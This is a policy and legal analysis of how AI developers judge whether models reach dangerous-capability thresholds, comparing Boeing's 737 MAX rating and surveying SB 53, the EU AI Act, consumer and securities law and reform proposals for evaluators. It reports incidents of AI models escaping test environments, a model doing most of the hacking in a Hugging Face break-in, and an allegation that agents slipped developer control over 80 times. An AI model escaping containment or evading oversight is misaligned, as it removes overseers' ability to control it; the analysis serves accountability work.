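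| Leaving out an awkward number | The ten-second result | The experts' score that o1-preview had beaten on laboratory procedures |
| Using staff opinion in place of a test | The meeting of June 2016 | Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Choosing a label that attracts less scrutiny | "An addition to Speed Trim" | Google's description of the public Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental |
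| Keeping a rating after an incident | Boeing's position after the Lion Air crash | OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face break-in |

The closest parallel between Boeing and AI companies is that both rely on assumptions about people. A hazard class depends on what pilots will do when the software fails, and a finding that a model is safe depends on what a novice or a hacker could do with its help. Boeing overestimated pilots' abilities, while an AI company risks underestimating what people can do with its model. In each case, the company could have tested the assumption before it sold the product.

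The survey resembles the Boeing case less closely, because Anthropic disclosed it and let METR criticise it, whereas Boeing's meeting stayed secret until Congress investigated. The label resembles it even less, because investigators found an email that gave Boeing's reason for choosing its wording, and nobody has found a similar email at Google. OpenAI also had a better argument for keeping Sol's rating than Boeing had for its position, because another model did most of the hacking.

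The 2016 redesign has no good parallel in AI, because developers run new tests on their major models. The nearest case is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI may not have tested separately from the Thinking version.

### Where the comparison fails

Boeing could not sell the MAX until the FAA had certified it. No American regulator has to approve an AI company's determination before the company releases a model. The MAX is a worrying precedent because Boeing's hazard rating passed a check that AI companies don't face. But leading AI companies publish many of their test results, so outside critics can challenge them within days or weeks. Pilots and independent engineers had no such chance with MCAS, which most pilots hadn't heard of.

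Aviation also attaches numbers to its hazard classes. Two crashes from the same cause in under two years of service are plainly incompatible with one loss in a billion flight hours, so Boeing's rating is now indefensible. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has no number, so a determination based on it is much harder to refute.

Engineers could draw on decades of records about parts like those in the MAX. The committee's report includes a count of at least 216 cases since 2004 in which the type of sensor MCAS relied on had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. An AI company releases a new model every few months and has hardly any record of serious harm to use in estimating how often it will occur. A mistaken rating is therefore more excusable for an AI company than for Boeing, but the company also has less reason to be confident in its ratings.

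The dangers also differ. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker using an AI model can time an attack to do the most damage, try repeatedly and change methods. But a faulty sensor could bring down a MAX without anyone intending harm, while most of the misuse AI companies test for requires someone who intends harm and can get past the safeguards.

The MAX case is also well known because it ended in disaster. Boeing's employees handled dozens of other certification plans for the same plane, and flying had become much safer over the previous two decades while manufacturers did a good deal of the FAA's work. One failure can show how a rating may be skewed by a company's stake in it and go uncorrected, but not how often that happens. The same caution applies to the disputed AI releases, which critics picked out because something about them looked wrong.

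The committee needed an 18-month investigation, two dozen official interviews and the help of whistleblowers to document Boeing's motives, and it still could not say whether parts of the company's conduct were deliberate. Nobody has examined an AI company's determinations in comparable depth. Such an examination might find an email like the one from June 2013, or it might find that staff argued honestly about hard tests and made the best judgement they could.

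## Legal exposure for misleading statements about capability

AI developers can face legal action for deception, as Boeing did. No American statute yet requires them to be right about what their models can do, but several penalise misleading statements about it.

The company in the earlier example keeps its conclusion because it wants to launch. It announces in its system card that a new model is below the threshold for hacking, since the model solved 20 of 100 exercises and human apprentices solved 50. It omits that outsiders have since got the same model to solve 45. Every number in the card is true, and the staff sincerely believe the conclusion. Whether the company has broken the law depends on which law applies.

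| Law | Statements covered | What the other side must show | Who can sue | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, and compliance with the company's own framework | The statement was materially false or misleading; good faith and reasonableness together are a defence | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Information given to the European Commission, as well as failures to assess risk | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
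| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that could affect a consumer's choices | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers; no intent needed | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Claims likely to deceive the public | No intent needed | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation for prosecutors; injunctions and refunds for others |
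| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Statements that matter to investors | Intent or recklessness; investors must also show reliance and loss | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | Fines; investors' losses |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | The document a company files to sell shares | A material falsehood or omission; no intent needed from the company | Buyers of those shares | Buyers' losses, up to the offer price |

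### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, bans two kinds of misleading statements by AI developers (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The first ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's most capable models or how the developer manages that risk. The second covers statements about whether a developer follows its safety framework, and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

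To use the exception, the company in the example would have to show both that its staff sincerely believed the model was "below the threshold" and that saying so was reasonable when it knew about the score of 45. A company that had never heard of the better scaffolding would have a much stronger defence. In theory, a company could therefore break the law through motivated retention without lying, but no court has yet decided how much testing makes it reasonable to conclude that a model lacks a capability.

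The attorney general might not get that far, because the first ban depends on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". If the company's threshold concerned a person using the model to attack a water company, a false statement about that threshold might fall outside the ban. The definition also leaves out the automation of AI research, unless the model then escapes its developer's control. It includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but not information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

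The second ban could fill some of these gaps. If the company's framework promises tests with the best available scaffolding, and the system card implies that the company ran them, leaving out the 45 could mislead readers about whether the company followed its framework.

Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, whatever they tell the public. Forlini reported that the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI denies the accusation. Because companies choose their own rules, this duty gives them a reason to write vague ones. OpenAI could defend its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex partly because its framework was ambiguous. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

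SB 53 is stricter about late documents. By the day it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Deployment includes making a model available for others to use, so calling a public version a preview wouldn't postpone the deadline. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have been a violation if the law had been in force and the model had used enough computing power to qualify. When a company redacts a document, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

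Legislators weakened SB 53 in response to opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and adding the exception for reasonable good-faith statements. The committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. A one-line summary of a test might satisfy the bill.

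### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's 15 days. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the bill the legislature originally passed. OpenAI has backed the New York law and a version passed in Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both as stronger than SB 53, but New York's penalties for a misleading system card are about the same size as California's.

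The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it regulates the risk assessment as well as what the company says about it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and imposing fines. Fines could reach $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in annual turnover.

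In the example, the Commission wouldn't need to prove that anyone had read the system card and believed it. It could argue that the company was negligent to assess the risk using only the old scaffolding. If the company also left the 45 out of its reply to a formal request for information, that would be a separate ground for a fine.

A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer tells the Commission why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what margin of safety it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would make its reasoning fail. Reed and colleagues had looked for such conditions in three public reports from 2025 and found none. The public may still not see them, since the full report goes to the regulator, but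 the company will at least have committed to them in writing.

### Consumer protection after the Hugging Face incident

The FTC enforces a broad, long-standing ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that announces its tests have ruled out a danger therefore needs tests capable of ruling it out.

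This law is hard to apply to a system card, since few people choose a chatbot because it can't help someone build a weapon. But the FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims matter to consumers, which would help its case. The case would be stronger if the company had repeated the conclusion in advertising, or to businesses that asked about security before buying.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi reported the next day in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays that article, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to question executives. A demand for documents is not an accusation, but the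 FTC could find claims about what models can't do in the marketing materials. Nothing in the reported demands mentions capability thresholds.

The states acted sooner. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and fourteen other attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told it to preserve records of the Hugging Face intrusion, earlier incidents and any internal requests for better safeguards, and not to punish whistleblowers. California opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

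The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and reports that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

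The suit concerns OpenAI's statements about controlling its models, not whether the models could cause serious harm. California accuses OpenAI of testing models that "it knew to be dangerous". But if a court finds general assurances about monitoring misleading, prosecutors could use the same reasoning against general assurances that a model can't cause serious harm.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the community at large. It does not mention SB 53. One likely reason is that, as The Next Web noted, the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 defines most reportable incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this one caused none.

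The older law also has no good-faith exception, and its small penalties can add up. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, most of them individual leaflets, sales contacts and similar communications. A court might count a system card as one violation, or count one for each person who received it or each claim that repeated it, and the penalty would depend heavily on that choice.

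### What investors can sue over

Liability to investors has become a more serious risk for AI developers because more of them now sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Google's parent company and Meta already had public shareholders, and OpenAI has been preparing to go public.

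A false statement can be securities fraud only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. When a statement concerns an uncertain event, courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. Even a small chance that a model has a dangerous capability could therefore be material if the capability would stop a major launch.

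Plaintiffs must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, which is hard when testers sincerely believed their conclusion. Section 11 has no such requirement, but it covers only the registration statement that a company files before selling shares, not statements that appear only in a system card. If "below the threshold" appears in that filing and turns out to be false in an important way, the company can owe buyers their losses even if everyone was honest. For example, if a false statement in Anthropic's filing reduced the share price by a hypothetical 5% of the offer price, buyers could claim about $4 billion.

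The company could reply that its conclusion was an opinion. The Supreme Court addressed that defense in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a company that had told investors it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Courts have since applied the same approach to securities fraud.

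The justices' examples apply fairly easily to statements about capability. A company that declares its conduct lawful may mislead investors if it hasn't consulted a lawyer, because they would expect it to have done so, or if it knows that the federal government takes the opposite view. But it needn't disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed when six senior colleagues had approved.

An AI company could likewise probably keep quiet about a single tester who thought the model was over the threshold. It would be in much more trouble if it had done no serious elicitation, or if outside evaluators it had hired had reached the opposite conclusion. Leaving out the score of 45 is closer to these cases, because an investor who read that the model solved 20 exercises would assume the company didn't know of a much higher result, when it did. Some statements in system cards are also claims of fact rather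 than opinions. For example, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The error METR found in that report was probably too small to matter to investors.

So far, most of the SEC's cases about AI have been against companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In 2025, the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by advertising automation when contract workers completed the purchases by hand. Companies that understate capability do so for different reasons, and they harm investors in a different way.

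In a closer precedent, Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors by assuring them the plane was safe while knowing that MCAS was a continuing safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC relied on negligence, which is enough for some SEC charges but not for a fraud suit by private investors.

Investors in an AI company would also need to have lost money because of the false statement. Such a loss is likely if the truth comes out through a disaster or a government order to take the model down. If it comes out through a new finding that the model is more capable than the company had said, the shares might rise. Investors would then have no loss to sue over, even if the public had been in danger for months.

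### Employees who disagree

Much of the evidence in these cases would have to come from inside the company. An outsider can see a score of 20 in a system card but may never learn that a tester saw a score of 45 and objected.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A materially misleading system card could count as a breach, in which case an employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company misled the public, not proof that the model is dangerous.

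If the company then dismisses the tester, and the tester shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and, if the company loses, to pay the tester's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

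The biggest gap in SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they don't cover contractors. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, even though outside specialists do a good deal of dangerous-capability testing. The protections also don't cover going to a journalist. Employees in other jobs can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but that law is less help to someone who fears a danger and can't name a law the company has broken.

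Anyone, including a contractor, can also report a suspected securities violation to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward. Neither law requires anyone to come forward, and the Boeing employees who knew about the ten-second simulator result apparently didn't report it.

### A reason to say less

A ban on misleading statements can make a developer reluctant to publish details. A company that reports how many attempts a model had, what tools it used, how experts scored and how staff voted has made perhaps a dozen claims that a prosecutor could check, while a company that writes only that its experts consider the model below the threshold has made one vague claim that is very hard to disprove. METR could point out an inaccurate sentence about Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had described the survey.

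American securities law strengthens this incentive. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main part of Rule 10b-5, investors can't sue for fraud over pure silence but can sue over half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In the example, publishing the score of 20 without the 45 could create more liability than publishing no score.

The incentive to stay silent is weaker for system cards than for voluntary statements, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish at least a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and penalises them if they don't. No law requires an executive to discuss catastrophic risk in an interview or a blog post, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The good-faith exception should reduce the fear of liability, but only for companies confident that a court would find their statements reasonable.

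Anthropic's share filing gives mixed evidence about how companies respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk. But 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks to the business, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. These accounts are compatible, because a company can list many risks, which helps it defend itself if something goes wrong, while keeping a calm tone that helps it sell shares. The warnings may not help much if they present a danger as a mere possibility after it has already happened, since courts have allowed investors to sue over such warnings.

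Liability can also encourage a more honest answer. A lawyer worried only about misleading statements would prefer "we cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" to "the model is below the threshold," because the first can hardly turn out to be false. But it is also a concession, and the company's safety framework attaches burdensome requirements to it.

### Concessions as evidence

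Conceding that a model could cause serious harm can help people who later sue its developer. To prove negligence, they generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company that has formally called its model dangerous would struggle to deny that. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety measures a company took after an accident to prove negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from fixing problems. That rule doesn't cover warnings the company gave before the accident.

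Plaintiffs are already using developers' warnings in this way. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026, seeking to halt further development of frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' own statements. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's share filing that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law encourages companies to disclose such risks to investors, and these plaintiffs are using the disclosure to argue that development should stop.

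Most of those quotations are general warnings about AI, which companies would probably give anyway for publicity or to influence legislation. A formal determination about a particular model would be more useful to someone injured by that model. But denying a capability is also risky, because if internal messages show that the developer's staff had doubts, a jury may judge the denial more harshly than a concession followed by reasonable safeguards. Admitting a danger is most likely to hurt a company that then does too little about it, which is what California accuses OpenAI of doing.

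A company that fears being blamed for how it tests may test less thoroughly, and would then find it easier to conclude that its models are harmless. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced, complex attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. They also criticised it for switching off its usual misuse filters, although such tests require doing so. The demand for better containment was reasonable after a break-in, but if OpenAI had stopped those tests for long, it would have had much less evidence on which to concede that Astra had reached Critical.

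### Penalties compared with the cost of conceding

SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is tiny next to the cost of a concession. At the revenue rate it reported in May 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eleven minutes. OpenAI probably spent at least four times as much on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Prosecutors could count several violations, but even if they counted each of the four risk tiers missing from each of three OpenAI releases separately, the maximum would be only $12 million.

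Such a penalty should barely affect a decision. In the earlier invented example, conceding cost the company $200 million and a wrong denial cost it $2 billion, so its threshold for conceding was 10%. If a wrong denial were also certain to bring a $1 million penalty, the threshold would fall to 9.995%. The original $10 million would have lowered it to 9.95%. A European fine of $1.2 billion would lower it to 6.25%, which is noticeably lower but still far above the 0.2% at which the public would want a concession. These figures assume that the penalties are certain, and no fine is, so the real effects would be smaller.

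The records and statements SB 53 requires may matter more than its penalties. A finding that a company had misled the public could help investors sue for far larger sums, and might alarm customers. The law also gives employees a specific violation to report.

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have penalised a developer for concluding that its model was incapable of serious harm. California has not announced any SB 53 penalty over the Midas Project's complaints, and the FTC's investigation has not produced a public case about a capability claim. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

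## Proposals to counter the incentive

Fines as small as California's barely change what a developer gains by concluding that its model is incapable of serious harm. Some reformers would let outsiders test the model or block its release, or would define in advance what counts as incapable. Others would make the developer publish more of its reasoning, or reduce what it loses by admitting that its model could cause such harm. AI companies have tried few of these ideas for long, and the best evidence for any of them comes from factories in India.

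### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

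Of the 473 plants in the two-year trial, 240 stayed under the old rules and 233, chosen at random, moved to new ones. Under the new rules, plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

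Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). In rechecks, 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Many auditors had apparently written down a plausible number that would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform didn't work merely by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

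The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from accurate readings, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so it can't show which mattered most.

### What carries over to AI

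Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill, obtained by Politico, with rules that resemble parts of the Gujarat reform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That condition is too weak, because a plant in Gujarat could put pressure on an auditor without tying the fee to a clean reading. It could hire somebody else the following year. In the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, advisers on a fixed fee were also biased.

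Anthropic's broader policy framework comes closer to what worked. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, meant to stop companies picking the most lenient one. But random assignment is harder when only a handful of organisations can do the work and each has its own speciality. A laboratory-safety group, for example, can't do the job of a team of hackers. Evaluators will also work with the same few developers repeatedly, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms.

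Rechecks would also work differently for AI models. An engineer who rechecks a chimney can find that the first reading was too high or too low. A team that retests an AI model learns much more from a higher score than from a lower one, because a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. Paying evaluators to agree with a recheck could therefore reward two teams for making the same mistake. It would be better to pay extra to a team that shows a model can do something the first team missed.

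The biggest difference between auditing emissions and evaluating an AI model is access. An emissions auditor mainly needs to reach the chimney, and the state can force the plant to let the auditor in. An AI evaluator may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the developer's best scaffolding, and records of earlier tests, all of which the developer controls.

Anthropic has begun to give outsiders more of this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-person team's equipment and office space and can require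 METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. His conclusion goes too far, because METR called Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate even though its terms let the company veto publication. But METR could still lose its access after criticising Anthropic.

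Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model test it too late. Such testers could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which involved a model still in development. Apollo benefits from this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the argument.

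Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has its own interest in models reaching the market.

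### Government testers and the power to block

Government testers don't depend on AI developers for business. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with mandatory independent audits.

Others prefer private verifiers licensed by the government. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government can't run the tests for catastrophic risks because those tests don't exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity, and that competition gives them a reason to improve. But competition can make verifiers worse, as in Gujarat, if the companies under review choose among them.

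A tester's finding matters more if somebody can act on it. The US government has already taken a leading model off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that the government's supposedly voluntary review of new models now amounts to a licensing system. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any intention of creating one. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the government still hadn't published its review framework, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

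Such secrecy could strengthen the incentive to deny a capability. If a developer doesn't know what the government will do when it admits that a model is dangerous, it has to consider the possibility of a complete ban. Clear rules that let a dangerous model stay on sale with adequate safeguards would make the consequences of admitting the danger easier to predict and probably less severe.

A regulator can also approve a wrong conclusion about safety, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX after handing much of the checking to Boeing. Amodei nevertheless proposed in June 2026 that AI be regulated the way aviation is. He wanted the government to require technical testing and audits, and to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards.

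Anthropic's draft bill is more limited. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a 3% chance that a model has a catastrophic capability could justify expensive safeguards even if there is no evidence that an attack is about to happen.

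### Deciding in advance what would count

Whoever runs the tests, someone still has to judge whether the results show that a model is incapable of serious harm. Reed and colleagues found that none of three major safety reports from 2025 named results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. A developer could fix this by giving an outsider, before testing starts, a list of the tests, the tools, the number of attempts, and the combination of results that would lead the company to concede that it can't rule out serious harm.

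Medicine has tried something similar by requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome measure in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of 25 after the requirement began. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that researchers previously had too much freedom to choose which result to emphasise.

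A developer could still set a threshold it knows its model won't reach, so an outsider needs to judge the threshold as well as record it. Better scaffolding may also appear after the developer has listed the results that would count, so the developer should be free to concede on evidence it hadn't foreseen, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But it should need outside agreement to dismiss a result on the list.

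### Treating a threshold as reached unless ruled out

Under an ordinary rule, a developer declares a model dangerous only if it finds good evidence of a dangerous capability, so poor testing helps it avoid making that declaration. A default rule instead treats the model as dangerous until the developer has ruled the capability out. OpenAI relied on such a rule for ChatGPT agent, as did Anthropic for Opus 4.

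The rule works only if weak tests can't rule anything out. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having the capability, and tests wrongly flag a harmless model 5% of the time. A negative result from a thorough test that would catch the capability 80% of the time lowers the probability to 5%. A negative result from a rushed test that would catch it only 40% of the time lowers the probability to about 14%. A developer that had to get below 10% would need the thorough test, and would have to show that its test was that good. Kaur's way of measuring testers' skill would help show this.

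No developer's framework sets a probability below which a risk counts as "ruled out", so the term can mean almost anything. In Anthropic's staff survey, the most reassuring answer covered every probability below 50%. But if the threshold were very strict, a developer might have to treat nearly all its models as dangerous, and customers would put up with filters that prevented little harm.

### Margins below a threshold

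A margin lowers the line at which a developer starts acting. In the earlier invented example, apprentices solved 50 exercises, and better scaffolding raised the model's score from 20 to 45, a factor of 2.25. A company that expected outsiders to make a similar improvement after launch could set its own line at 50 ÷ 2.25, or about 22. A score of 20 would then be a narrow pass, and 45 would clearly require a response.

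Anthropic's 2025 policy worked somewhat like this. It required a model to be far enough below a threshold but didn't specify how far. A published number would be easier to check. But a margin can't correct a dishonest or careless measurement. If Gujarat had lowered its limit without changing how it hired auditors, the auditors would probably have reported lower numbers.

### Thresholds shared across companies

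A company with a strict safety threshold may lose customers to a competitor with a looser one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would leave companies free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the minimum would be based on the expected harm that AI adds. The expected harm from each type of attack is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. The harm AI adds is the difference between this figure with and without AI, summed across attack types.

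In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5 million in damage per success would produce $100 million in expected annual harm. If an AI model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, it would add $200 million, for a total of $300 million.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the company releases the model. The figure would be $40 million if restricting the model to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, and $600 million if letting anyone download it tripled the harm. With a shared limit of $100 million, the company could offer the model to vetted customers but not to everyone, which is a more useful answer than a yes or no about the model alone.

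The weakness of this approach is that its inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased that harm by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and a company that wanted a low answer could argue for a low value at every step.

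They also found the companies' cyber thresholds hard to combine. OpenAI's High level and Google's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's on the damage that would follow, so a model could reach one and not the other. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In biology, Anterola and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to support any number.

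One proposal is a shared threshold for automated AI research, which its proponents think is already workable. They would measure the rate of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. This avoids asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague. But a break in the trend may become clear only after progress has been dangerously fast for some time. OpenAI acknowledged this drawback in its own measure.

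*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set the levels instead, within six months. It models them on the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, in which each level requires certain protections. A government scale would stop companies from rewriting their own thresholds, although they would presumably lobby over the wording.

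### What developers and auditors disclose

Better reporting would still let developers decide whether their models are capable of serious harm, but it would make those decisions easier to challenge. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide similar to STREAM for reporting on models that companies use internally, designed to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, so a report published at launch would have come after that period of internal use.

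One guide covers what harm a model or a malicious employee could do, whether either shows signs of a motive, and what opportunities the company's controls leave open. It proposes that companies send regulators the details of their defences against malicious employees in confidence, because publishing those details could help someone get around the defences.

Staufer and colleagues propose similar standards for the evaluators. An "audit card" would describe who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Of the 20 reports the researchers studied, 12 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds.

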